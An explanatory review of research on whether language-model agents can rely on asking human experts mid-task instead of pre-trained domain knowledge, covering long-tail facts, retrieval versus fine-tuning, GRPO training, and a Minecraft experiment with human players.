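# Can On-Demand Expert Help Replace Built-In Domain Knowledge in Language-Model Agents?

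## What is the proposal, and what can an agent be missing?

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that works on a task over many steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. It acts through tools, which let it run a command, query a database, open a web page or move a character in a video game. Developers have built agents for software engineering, research and customer service. An agent that is generally good at this kind of work can still fail at a particular job because it lacks specialised knowledge.

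On-demand expert help is one proposed remedy for an agent's lack of domain knowledge. The agent starts work on its own and, when it gets stuck, asks a knowledgeable person, who answers while the task is still running. With pre-loaded knowledge, the more familiar remedy, developers train the model on the subject before the task begins.

### How knowledge reaches an agent

Pre-loaded knowledge sits in a model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside its network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers set these weights in stages. In pre-training, they feed the model a huge and varied collection of text and other data, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Later stages refine the model. They include fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of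 radiological images, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's good outputs and penalises its bad ones. Reinforcement learning can both improve a model's skill in a subject and instil a habit, such as asking for help at the right moment.

Using a model after training normally doesn't change its weights, so an agent can learn something new during a task only by reading it. One way to supply that material is retrieval, in which software looks up documents during the task and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. Another is a skill file, a written package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load for a whole class of tasks. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) proposes such skills as the basic unit in which a company should record its institutional knowledge for agents. A cheaper agent can also consult an advisor model, a stronger model that gives advice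 while the agent keeps control of the task, or it can ask a person.

*LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, a survey by Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), lists three roles for people who work with agents: supplying information the agent lacks (login details, constraints, domain expertise), giving feedback on its output, and taking control when the stakes are high. People can do any of these before, during or after the task. On-demand expert help covers only the case where a person supplies knowledge during the task because the agent asked for it. Stepping in uninvited is a different job and takes more of the person's time, since they have to keep watching the agent.

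### The proposal

The case for on-demand help starts from long-tail knowledge, which some tasks need but which appears rarely or never in training data. A small fraction of facts appears constantly in web text, while most hardly appear at all. Researchers have no agreed definition of the long tail. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey, uses a broad one that includes little-documented languages and cultures, specialised facts and working procedures, and events more recent than the model's training data.

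In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) propose that developers stop trying to build everything in the tail into agents and instead teach them to reason together with an expert, which they call "a more scalable strategy." They argue that the agent must ask only when it truly needs to, or it loses the independence that made it useful. It must also turn the expert's advice into a plan that works, because people give loose, incomplete advice. Their design, which they tested in the video game Minecraft, treats the expert as another tool. The model writes a question, receives the expert's reply as part of its input text, and can ask again before it commits to a plan.

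### Missing rules and missing strategies

Their leading example is a small task in Minecraft, where players dig up materials and combine them into tools. The agent has to make a stone pickaxe, so it plans to find stone, mine it and craft the pickaxe. The plan sounds sensible but fails because the agent is missing the rule that players can mine stone only with a pickaxe. It should have made a wooden pickaxe first.

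Suppose somebody tells the agent the rule. The agent makes its wooden pickaxe, then wanders over the surface without finding any stone. It now has all the rules it needs but lacks the strategy of digging down, which human players know from experience is the best way to find stone.

Wang and colleagues think that the usual remedies can supply the rule but not the strategy. They argue that fine-tuning could teach the rule, but no fixed dataset could cover every practical strategy for every situation. A game wiki also contains the rule, but it can't detect that an agent is lost on the surface and prompt it to dig. They conclude that the agent needs a source that can reason about its circumstances, and that only a human expert can currently do this.

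The last step is the weakest. "Dig down to find stone" fits in one sentence, which a training set, a wiki or a skill file could hold. The agent must still connect that sentence with its own position, and a capable model might do that without help. An advisor model could also look at the agent's situation and respond to it. The pickaxe example makes it plausible that strategies are harder to pre-load than rules, but only experiments can settle whether a person is needed to supply them.

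The example fits the argument better as a case of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people use but find hard to put into words. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, and *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) summarises it as an asymmetry between what people can do and what they can readily state. An experienced player who is asked to write down everything they know about finding materials will probably leave most of it out, but may think of the right advice at once when shown a stuck agent. Such advice probably seems too obvious to players to mention, so a written guide might omit it.

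Tacit knowledge also creates a difficulty for the proposal, because on-demand help relies on the agent to notice that it needs help. *PRAXIS* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes undocumented agreements between the parts of a large software system, scattered across components that different people built. An agent that does not know of such an agreement gets no cue that anything is missing, so it may well not realize that it should ask.

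### Private information

Rules and strategies are general, so an agent that has them can apply them to every stone pickaxe. Private information is a fact about one task or one organisation that no public source contains. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that depend on such facts to test whether agents will ask for them. In one task the agent has to count the "quick pit stops" in a database, but it cannot look up how short a stop must be to count as quick. A motor-racing engineer could suggest a reasonable figure and still be wrong, because the right figure is whatever the person who wants the count has in mind. The "expert" on private information is therefore whoever holds the fact, even if they know little else about the subject.

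The benchmark counts something as a gap of this kind only if it has an exact answer that the agent cannot find in the files, infer from the database or guess. The designers rule out common engineering defaults, such as three retries after a failed connection, because an experienced developer would guess them. Some of the gaps are missing values like the pit-stop threshold. In others, the request has several reasonable readings, as with which countries count as "the Middle East", or contradicts itself, as in a question about northern Californian schools that names southern ones.

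In real companies, some private knowledge leaves traces in the records. *Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark of agents working with business records, distinguishes the ability to compute over a company's data from knowledge of which records the company relies on. Several records may contain plausible figures when nothing indicates which is right. A careful agent would have to notice, for example, that one project stopped changing on a certain day. The agent might work out the answer itself, or a colleague might tell it in a few seconds.

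Public training data cannot contain a client's unstated threshold, so pre-loading knowledge cannot work on a task like the pit-stop count. An experiment in which help succeeds on such tasks shows that help is useful, but it is almost no evidence on whether help could replace training on rules and strategies, where training could work.

### Slips and knowledge gaps

An agent can also fail at a task without lacking any knowledge. *SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) divides agents' failures into slips, which the agent can fix by trying again because it already knows enough to succeed, and knowledge gaps, which no number of retries will fix. Expert time spent on slips is largely wasted, since a retry costs much less.

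Retrying can help an agent that has some chance of success on each attempt, but not one whose plan cannot work. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 1/32, this chance is about 64% after 32 attempts and about 96% after 100. With *p* = 0, it stays at zero. The agent that tries to mine stone with its bare hands has *p* = 0 for as long as it sticks to its plan. The agent wandering over the surface is closer to the first case, since it might stumble on exposed stone. Attempts are not always independent, though. An agent that sees its bare hands fail may work out from the failure that it needs a tool, without help from an expert.

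*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) estimates *p*, which nobody observes directly, by giving a model 32 fresh attempts at each task. The small model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts on one command-line task and never succeeded on another. The single success indicates that the model can do the first task, but unreliably. The 32 failures are harder to interpret, because a model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would fail all 32 attempts slightly more than half the time. "Cannot" here therefore means only that the model did not succeed in 32 attempts.

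Repeated failures don't show whether an agent lacks a fact or has all the facts but lacks the skill to use them. The direct test is to give the agent the fact and run the task again. Trinh and colleagues built this test into their benchmark. They kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without the missing answers and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time with them.

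Retrying also requires a way to identify the successful attempt. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, separate coverage (a correct answer appears among the attempts) from identifiability (the available evidence distinguishes it from the others), and they prove that more attempts can raise coverage without adding any identifiability. For the pit-stop count, for example, an agent could run its query with ten different thresholds and hit the right one, but nothing in the database would show which one was right. When a program either passes or fails its tests, the results identify the successful attempt. Elsewhere the agent has to judge its own work, and Liu and colleagues point out that it then has little basis for telling a correct interpretation from a confidently wrong one. On the task that Qwen3.5-9B solved once in 32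 attempts, it rated 31 of the attempts as successes.

In one kind of failure, between the slip and the gap, a model has stored a fact in its weights but fails to produce it when the question comes in an unfamiliar form. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of a model that can say where Oasis played its first gig but, given the name of the club, cannot say which band debuted there. A model can recover some of these facts if it reasons for longer before answering. An expert who provides one is supplying a fact the model already stores, and a hint from a document might have worked as well.

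### What "replace" could mean

Three claims of very different strength can hide behind the statement that expert help replaces pre-loaded knowledge, and each needs its own experiment.

The weakest claim is that an agent does better with expert help than without it. To test this, researchers run the same agent on the same tasks with and without an expert and compare the success rates. They usually report the difference in percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 50% is 10 points. The unaided agent should get as many attempts and as much time as the aided one. Otherwise, some of the expert's apparent benefit may come from trying again.

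A stronger claim is that expert help beats other sources of the same knowledge. To test it, the agent without an expert must get a substitute, such as a wiki, a skill file or an advisor model. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *What Should an LLM Know?*, offer a good example of this design. They study how to choose settings for complex software, where trials are resource-intensive, and limit every method to 24 measured trials. Before the search, a language model gets its domain knowledge from its own list of rules, from documents or a preliminary scan of the data, or from human experts who correct its rules by email. Because the tasks and the trial limit are fixed, the main difference is the source of the knowledge. However, these experts advise before the search, so a test of on-demand help would have to provide the advice during the task. Wang and colleagues compared their agent with an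 unaided one and with a version that only showed the expert a log of its actions. They did not compare it with an agent that had a wiki or one fine-tuned on Minecraft, the two alternatives they argue against.

This second comparison also depends on who plays the expert. Many experiments use a simulated expert, a model or program that answers in place of a person. In HiL-Bench, a language model has a list of the correct answers and gives one only when the agent asks the right question, which makes it a fair stand-in for a client who knows a particular fact. Liu and colleagues instead use a strong general model, Claude Opus, as the subject-matter expert. This kind of experiment measures how much an advisor model helps, but it doesn't show what a human specialist would have added.

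The strongest claim is that help makes domain training unnecessary. Testing it requires four versions of one agent: with neither domain training nor help, with training only, with help only, and with both. For the claim to hold, the agent with help only must do at least as well as the agent with training only, and the agent with both must do only slightly better than the agent with help only. The agent would still need general training, because it has to know what a pickaxe is before it can use advice about one. Wang and colleagues also gave the part of their system that talks to the expert extra training on general question-answering, with no Minecraft material.

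Their word "scalable" is part of this strongest claim, which therefore covers cost as well as success. Developers pay for training once and spread the expense over every later task, but an expert's time adds a new cost with each request unless somebody stores the answer where the next agent can find it. A fair test would therefore follow the four agents through a long run of tasks and count both successes and hours of expert time.

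## Why might more training data fail to fill the gap?

If training on more text could close an agent's knowledge gaps, on-demand experts would be at most a stopgap. Wang and colleagues assume that it can't. Solid evidence supports this assumption for facts that few documents mention, though less strongly for today's largest models than for those of 2022. For strategies, the assumption rests mostly on an argument that is weaker than it looks.

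### How training loses a rare fact

During pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The model learns facts as a by-product. After training on a passage about Dante's birth in Florence, it gives "Florence" a slightly higher probability when asked where Dante was born. A single adjustment rarely makes the right answer the most probable one, so the model needs to be trained on the fact more than once.

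Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured these small gains as they happened. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and continued training them with added passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that they knew exactly when each fact entered the training data. They repeated some passages ten times, 100 training steps apart, and showed others once. The probability the model assigned to the correct words jumped soon after it trained on a passage, then fell again as it trained on other text, but the gains built up when the passage was repeated.

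The forgetting was roughly logarithmic. Let *R*(*t*) be the share of the accumulated gain that survives *t* steps after its last peak. Then *R*(*t*₂) − *R*(*t*₁) ≈ −*a* log(*t*₂/*t*₁), where *a* is a positive constant, so each doubling of *t* removes the same share of the original gain until none is left. Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold" for the interval between mentions of a fact. If the interval is longer than this, the model loses the gain from each mention before the next mention and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. They extrapolated the threshold from fitted curves, so it remains a hypothesis.

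If Chang and colleagues are right, the mix of the training text matters more than its amount. If developers double a dataset by adding more of the same kind of text, a rare fact gets twice as many mentions, but the distance between them stays the same. Mentions that were farther apart than the threshold still are. Adding text about the neglected subject would shorten the distance, and Chang and colleagues suspect that this is why large, varied datasets help. They also found that the 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each encounter with a fact than a 1-billion-parameter one, but versions that had already trained on more text gained no more than earlier versions.

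Rare facts have other disadvantages. Badhe and colleagues point out that facts share weights, so adjustments for common patterns can overwrite those for rare ones. Even if a model retains a rare fact, it may not output it. To keep the output coherent, many systems discard the least probable candidates for the next token, and the correct but rare word may be among them. However, *LMEnt* (2025), which traces mentions of people, places and things through a model's training data, concludes that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns and forgets.

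### Do larger models solve the problem?

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of a large set of trivia questions. A document counted as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The counts are rough, because when the researchers read a sample of 300 documents counted as relevant, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

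Two checks by Kandpal and colleagues give strong evidence that models do poorly on questions about rare facts because few training documents cover them, not because the questions are harder. First, people who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. Second, the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on those that had had few, because the first model had already missed most of them.

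Kandpal and colleagues expected only small gains from a training dataset five times as large. They also expected new sources to add little variety, because five separately collected datasets ranked the questions in nearly the same order by number of relevant documents. Larger models did better, but extending the trend among BLOOM models suggested that good accuracy on rare questions would take a quadrillion or even a quintillion parameters, thousands to millions of times as many as BLOOM has.

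That forecast now looks much too pessimistic, although the newer tests use different questions. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about facts from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. Kimi K3, an open model with more than a trillion parameters, failed outright on only 2.4% of the questions. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the failure rate fell from 81% at 2 billion parameters to 8.5% at 397 billion.

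Some of these facts are less obscure than the pages they came from. One question asks for Mother Teresa's birth date, and Pan and colleagues kept only answers they could confirm on authoritative public sites. They also chose facts on which sources disagree. Even Kimi K3 gave both versions of these facts only 52% of the time. Rarity still mattered, since models tended to omit the second version more often when fewer documents supported it.

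Some of the remaining failures occur because the model has stored a fact but fails to recall it. Calderon and colleagues tested storage by giving a model the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the answer, and recall by asking it plain questions. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning first, it recalled only 63% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 85% from the most-visited. With reasoning, it recalled about 83% and 96%. An agent that fails on such a fact should therefore try reasoning for longer before it asks an expert, because this costs less than the expert's time.

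Wikipedia is a favourable case, because developers are likely to prioritise it in training. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested more obscure facts, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some of the hardest ask about computer scientists whose work has only 10 to 50 citations, and the model must name the person's field and something real connected with their work. Among 93 open models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to overall accuracy. The best models scored only 22% to 28% on the most obscure level, and some of their correct answers were lucky guesses. The scores are low partly because Li reserved this level for questions that a leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had missed.

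Li also compared models of the same size released at different times between September 2023 and June 2026. The newer models did not recall a significantly larger share of the facts. Newer models have usually trained on more text, so this suggests that extra text is a poor substitute for extra parameters. Li's explanation is that a model can't infer an arbitrary fact, such as a particular museum's founding year, from other things it has learned, so it has to use some of its parameters to store that fact.

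### The rare-disease result

These gaps appear to affect medical diagnosis. Badhe and colleagues report that open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when given the relevant symptoms. That figure comes from *MIMIC-RD* by Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026), which used the hospital notes of 145 patients with 192 confirmed rare-disease diagnoses among them. The researchers gave five open models a list of each patient's symptoms and other findings, about 128 per patient on average, and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, missed about 60%, and the other four missed between 62.5% and 77%.

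The study is only weak evidence about training data. A disease that few patients have can be widely written about, and the researchers did not measure how often each disease appeared in training text. The patients usually had at least one finding from the published description of their disease, but the models tended to fail when the findings were ambiguous or the typical signs were missing. Sorting through 128 findings takes diagnostic skill as well as knowledge. All five models are also well behind the best current ones.

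Extra medical training brought no obvious benefit. OpenBioLLM 70B, a version of Llama 3 with further training on medical material, found 26% of the diseases, compared with 40% for the general-purpose Llama 3.3. But the two models come from different releases of Llama, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the medical training.

### Can a fixed source teach strategy?

Wang and colleagues argue that fixed sources can supply rules but not strategies. A rule holds everywhere in the game, but the right strategy depends on the situation, and in their argument this is a bigger obstacle than rarity. Digging down, for example, helps an agent that needs stone but not one that needs wood. In one of their examples, the agent searches for wood in a treeless desert until its time runs out.

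No dataset could cover every such situation, but human players haven't met them all either. They generalise from a limited number of games, and a model trained on enough accounts of play might do the same. If it can work out from "trees don't grow in deserts" that it should go somewhere else, it doesn't need an entry for every desert. Some models will fail to do this, but that is a limit of those models and may not last. The planning model in this experiment, Qwen-plus, sometimes lacked even the basic rules of the game, so its failures are poor evidence of what a stronger model could do with those rules.

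A more serious difficulty is that good accounts of practice may not exist. Badhe and colleagues note that little text documents diagnostic workflows, legal procedures and technical practices. AI researchers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they built expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist by applying IF-THEN rules. A medical rule might be that if a patient has certain symptoms, then a certain disease is likely. Obtaining the rules was so slow that researchers called it the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

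*BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) describes how "knowledge engineers" tried to draw out what experts know. They interviewed experts using prepared questions, asked them to think aloud as they worked, and later went back over difficult decisions with them. But experts tend to leave out steps that have become automatic, and much of their judgement proved hard to write down as rules.

Language models remove part of the bottleneck because they can learn from ordinary explanations, so nobody has to translate an expert's judgement into formal rules. Someone must still draw those explanations out of the expert. Zou and Xu pair an expert with a questioner who presses for the reasons behind each judgement, and they report that an hour of conversation yields 10 to 20 training examples. They tried this on fiction writing, acting as expert and questioner themselves. Three language models rated the naturalness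 of the reasoning in 20 of these examples at 4.8 on average, against 1.3 for 20 examples that the expert wrote alone. These scores do not show whether a model would learn good judgement from the examples.

Expert rules can also be used to generate training data. *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) uses a medical expert system to simulate cases covering 575 rare diseases, then trains a model on them to suggest possible diagnoses. The motive was that GPT-4o, without such help, listed the right disease in its top five suggestions only 57% of the time.

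### Retrieval and fine-tuning compared

When a rare fact is written down somewhere, the agent can look it up instead of relying on its weights. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing each answer, the models no longer did worse on rare questions and even did better on them than on common ones. Adding three paragraphs found by ordinary keyword search also helped most on rare questions. In *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024) found that retrieval beat fine-tuning by a large margin in StableLM2, a small model.

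Retrieval also has trouble with rare subjects. Many modern search tools are "dense retrievers", which use a trained model to match texts by meaning instead of shared words. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that these tools systematically miss some rare subjects. One reason, according to *RPDR* (2026), is that they struggle to tell apart obscure people with similar names. The retriever may match the common name "John" and overlook the unusual part of the name that identifies the person.

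Fine-tuning has improved since 2024. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) notes that continuing to train a model on the raw documents often gives shallow memorisation. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead had language models rewrite each document in many different ways and write questions about it with explained answers, then trained small models on both kinds of text. This made rare facts common in the training data. The rewording probably matters too, since Chang and colleagues found that models tend to forget paraphrased passages more slowly than exact copies.

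Han and colleagues compared this training with retrieval on fictional stories (QuaLITY), patient records (LongHealth) and company financial reports (FinanceBench). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two 8-billion-parameter models.

| Test | Model | Retrieval only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuaLITY | Llama 3.1 | 65.3 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| QuaLITY | Qwen3 | 69.2 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
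| LongHealth | Llama 3.1 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 80.3 |
| LongHealth | Qwen3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 82.3 |
| FinanceBench | Llama 3.1 | 48.0 | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| FinanceBench | Qwen3 | 58.8 | 55.5 | 60.2 |

Fine-tuning beat retrieval in five of the six cases, but mostly by small margins. FinanceBench has only 150 questions, so fine-tuning's 4.6-point lead there with Llama amounts to about seven questions. Combining the two methods did better than either alone in all six cases and beat retrieval alone by 5.9 points on average, so a developer with a good collection of documents has reason to use both.

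The training takes a great deal of generated text. Han and colleagues estimate that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model needed 142 times as much text as the original stories to match retrieval, and a 1.7-billion-parameter version needed 813 times as much. The computing requirements are low enough to make this practical. They estimate their largest run at 18.5 hours on one high-end AI chip at its full rated speed, although a real run would take longer.

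These results apply to document collections that were new to the models, not to facts sorted by how rarely they appear. The answers were also in the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how well either method would work for a strategy nobody had written down.

### Learning by experiment

An agent can sometimes discover what no document contains. If it digs at random and hits stone, it has found the strategy without an expert, and it can reuse the strategy if it keeps a record. Wang and colleagues built their unaided agent from MP5, an earlier system that saves plans that worked in previous runs, and removed this memory to test what the agent could plan from its own knowledge. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means their experiment can't show whether an agent with more experience would have needed the expert.

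Experiment works best when mistakes do little harm and success is easy to recognise, as in mathematics. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites searches guided by language models that found new mathematical constructions and algorithms, and models that produced counterexamples to long-standing conjectures. No training document contained these results, but people or programs could check them. A medical agent cannot try out treatments on patients so freely. An agent can settle the pit-stop count by experiment only if it shows its results to the client, which means asking a person for help.

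### What training can reach

In principle, training can teach a model any knowledge that somebody has recorded and developers can obtain. If a fact is rare, developers can generate more text about it or use a larger model. In practice, they have to know that the fact matters before the task begins, whereas an expert can supply it when the agent gets stuck. Models can also learn strategies that experts have explained or that agents can practise safely. If knowledge is tacit and an agent can't discover it through practice, somebody has to put it into words before a model can be trained on it.

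Training cannot supply a fact that arises after training ends, such as this morning's change to a company's rules. Retrieval can supply it if somebody writes the change down. Neither can supply an intention that a client has never stated, so the agent has to ask or guess, however capable it becomes. In Minecraft, by contrast, players can write down the advice to dig for stone and agents can discover it, so the case for calling an expert there has to rest on cost and convenience.

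## What happened when a Minecraft agent could call on human players?

Wang and colleagues tested their proposal by letting a stuck Minecraft agent question experienced players. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 10% of the time alone and 82% of the time with help. But the researchers had first removed the agent's store of written game knowledge. In an earlier experiment with the system they adapted, that store had made almost as much difference as the players did here.

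### From a failed step to a new plan

The agent has two main parts. The planner, a general language model called Qwen-plus, breaks a task such as making a stone pickaxe into smaller steps. The controller, MineDreamer, carries out each step using only the images on the screen. If a step fails, the planner revises the plan and the agent tries again. Wang and colleagues' system, AHCE, adds three modules to this agent.

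One module decides when to ask for help. A step counts as failed when the controller has spent more than a fixed number of moves on it. The agent asks for help when the number of consecutive failures exceeds a limit, *N*. The researchers set *N* to 3 in the main experiment, so the agent asks after the fourth failure in a row. With an infinite limit, the agent would never ask and would behave exactly like the unaided agent.

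This rule is crude because it counts failures without distinguishing their causes. The agent sends the same request whether its controller repeatedly gets lost or its planner lacks the information that mining stone requires a pickaxe. The agent also has to fail four times before asking, even when it could have recognised at the start that it lacked a fact. Asking earlier would require a reliable way to recognise such gaps.

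The questioning module, a second language model (Qwen2.5 with either 7 billion or 32 billion parameters), then takes over. It reasons in writing about the agent's problem, asks the player questions, and produces a corrected plan. Because the module writes the plan, a vague or partial answer from the player can still be useful if the module can fill in the rest.

The last module usually adds the advice, such as using a wooden pickaxe on stone, to the planner's standing instructions. For advice about movement, it can insert a ready-made routine instead. When an agent is looking for wood in a desert, for example, the module can pick out a phrase such as "get out of the desert" and have the agent walk forward for ten seconds. The unaided agent has no such routine, so some of the benefit credited to the players may come from the walk itself, which a simple program could start after any long, unsuccessful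 search.

### How the questioning module learned to ask

Wang and colleagues trained the questioning module on MuSiQue, a set of general-knowledge questions that each require several facts in sequence, because they wanted it to learn how to use someone else's knowledge. If they had trained it on Minecraft, it might have succeeded by memorising facts about the game, and the experiment would have shown little about the value of the player's help.

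The method closely follows *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained the same Qwen models on the same collection to search Wikipedia. One question was who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where Martín Ramírez Pech's political party operates. The model searched for the name and got results about a different Martín Ramírez. It recognised the mistake, added "political party" to the search, concluded that the country was Mexico, and looked up the Mexican election. A model that questions a player similarly has to work out which fact is missing, ask for it, and try a different question if the reply doesn't provide it.

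Both teams used a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It needs no examples of good questions, only a way to score the final answer. For each training question, the model makes several separate attempts, and each attempt *i* earns a reward *rᵢ*. Chen and colleagues based the reward on the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer with no overlap still earned 0.1 if the model had followed the required format. GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group by calculating an "advantage":

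*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose one of five attempts is right and earns a reward of 1, while the other four are wrong but correctly formatted and earn 0.1 each. The mean is 0.28 and the standard deviation is 0.36, so the right attempt has an advantage of 2 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. Training makes the right attempt more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all five attempts earn the same reward, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the question.

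The full quantity that training tries to maximise, averaged over many questions with *G* attempts each, is:

(1/*G*) Σ min(*ρᵢAᵢ*, clip(*ρᵢ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)*Aᵢ*) − *β*·KL

Here *ρᵢ* is the probability of attempt *i* under the current model, divided by its probability under the version that produced it. The "clip" function keeps this ratio within *ε* of 1 (Chen and colleagues used 0.2), which removes the incentive to change the model drastically because of one lucky attempt. KL measures how far the model has drifted from the original, and *β* sets the penalty for drifting. PPO, an older method, trains a second model to predict how well each attempt should do. GRPO avoids this by using the group's average instead.

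Training of this kind worked well for Wikipedia searches. Chen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer to 22.3% of MuSiQue's test questions, compared with 8.7% for the best search method without such training. The trained model also did better on three other question sets it had not trained on. This supports Wang and colleagues' assumption that the skill carries over to new subjects, although switching from Wikipedia to a Minecraft player is a much bigger change than switching from one set of trivia questions to another.

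Unlike Wikipedia, a player has limited time. Chen and colleagues rewarded only the answer and its format, so extra searches carried no penalty, and their model searched more and more often as training went on. Wang and colleagues give the same training objective and describe no penalty for taking up an expert's time. If the module asks few questions, that is probably not because training discouraged it from asking more.

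### The experiment and its results

The experiment used 15 tasks, grouped by the minimum number of steps they required. Easy tasks took one to three steps (a crafting table, for example), medium tasks took four or five (a wooden sword), and hard tasks took six to nine (a stone pickaxe). Each trial took place in a newly generated world, and failing any step meant failing the task. Ten people who had played Minecraft before served as the experts, and each went through all 15 tasks once.

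For comparison, Wang and colleagues also ran the agent without the questioning module. When that agent got stuck, the player read the raw log of its actions and gave advice. The table shows average results, with times in seconds. "Player time" runs from when the player starts reading the request until they submit their advice.

| Version | Medium: success | Medium: player time | Hard: success | Hard: player time | Hard: total time |
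|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 64% | 0 | 10% | 0 | not given |
| Player reads the log | 86% | 81.0 | 68% | 310.1 | 1,513.7 |
| Questioning module, 7B | 94% | 57.2 | 78% | 122.3 | 1,325.8 |
| Questioning module, 32B | 96% | 32.7 | 82% | 79.4 | 1,265.6 |

All four versions completed every easy task without help. The larger questioning module raised success from 64% to 96% on medium tasks and from 10% to 82% on hard tasks. The player spent 79 seconds on a hard task that took 21 minutes in all. The unaided agent never mined iron ore, one of the hard tasks.

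If the 15 tasks divide equally among the three levels, each success rate comes from 50 trials, which would explain why all the rates are even percentages. The unaided agent would then have completed 5 of 50 hard tasks and the best aided version 41, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But Wang and colleagues give no average time for the unaided agent on hard tasks, so it is unclear whether that agent also had about 21 minutes to keep trying.

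### Getting advice and using it

The players presumably knew how to make a stone pickaxe in every version of the experiment, yet the agent still failed about a third of the hard tasks when it received their advice directly. According to Wang and colleagues, this is because raw advice is often loosely worded or leaves out necessary details. For instance, a player might say "dig down" and assume the agent will make a pickaxe first. A model that turns the advice into a complete plan can add the missing step.

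This explanation is plausible, but the gap between 68% and 82% is modest evidence for it. With 50 trials each, the difference is seven successes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +31 percentage points. Pooling the medium and hard tasks gives 89 successes in 100 trials with the questioning module and 77 in 100 without it, with an interval of about 2 to 22 points. The module probably helped, though by an uncertain amount. These intervals are calculated as if the trials were independent, which is not quite right because the same people and tasks recur.

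The module also changed two things at once. The player saw a specific question instead of a long log, and a model turned the reply into a plan. The first change probably accounts for most of the 74% reduction in player time on hard tasks, since answering a question is quicker than finding the problem in a log. Either change could have raised the success rate, the first too because people may give better advice when the question is clearer. A test that kept the questions but passed the player's replies to the planner unchanged would have separated the two effects.

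It is also unclear how much the module contributed from its own knowledge. Its extra training used MuSiQue rather than Minecraft data, but Qwen2.5 had already trained on general text that very likely included material about the game. Wang and colleagues did not test the module without a player. They also did not test Qwen2.5 in the same role without the GRPO training, so the benefit of that training is unknown. But the version with the raw log had no questioning module and still reached 68%, so the module's knowledge can't explain most of the improvement over 10%.

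For anyone building such a system, the reduction in player time may be more useful than the gain in success. It is proportionally larger, and even the small 7-billion-parameter module cut player time on hard tasks by 61%.

### Asking sooner or later

Wang and colleagues then varied the failure limit on two tasks, using the larger questioning module. The agent succeeded every time on the wooden sword task with limits of up to five, but its success on the stone pickaxe task fell sharply once the limit went above three. Low limits took up much more of the player's time. On the pickaxe task, raising the limit from one to three cut the player's share of the total time from nearly 30% to about 10%.

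A limit of three therefore looks like a good compromise for these tasks. Wang and colleagues chose it partly based on these results. Because both tasks are among the 15 in the main experiment, the main results may be slightly too favorable. There is no reason to expect the same limit to suit other agents or kinds of work.

The drop on the stone pickaxe means that asking for help late can do more harm than wasting time. Wang and colleagues suggest that in a long task, an agent that keeps trying on its own may get into a position from which it cannot recover. Total time on this task also became much less predictable as the limit rose, since some runs got lucky and others kept repeating themselves without progress. A few more attempts do little harm on the wooden sword, a medium task, because the unaided agent completes most tasks of that difficulty anyway.

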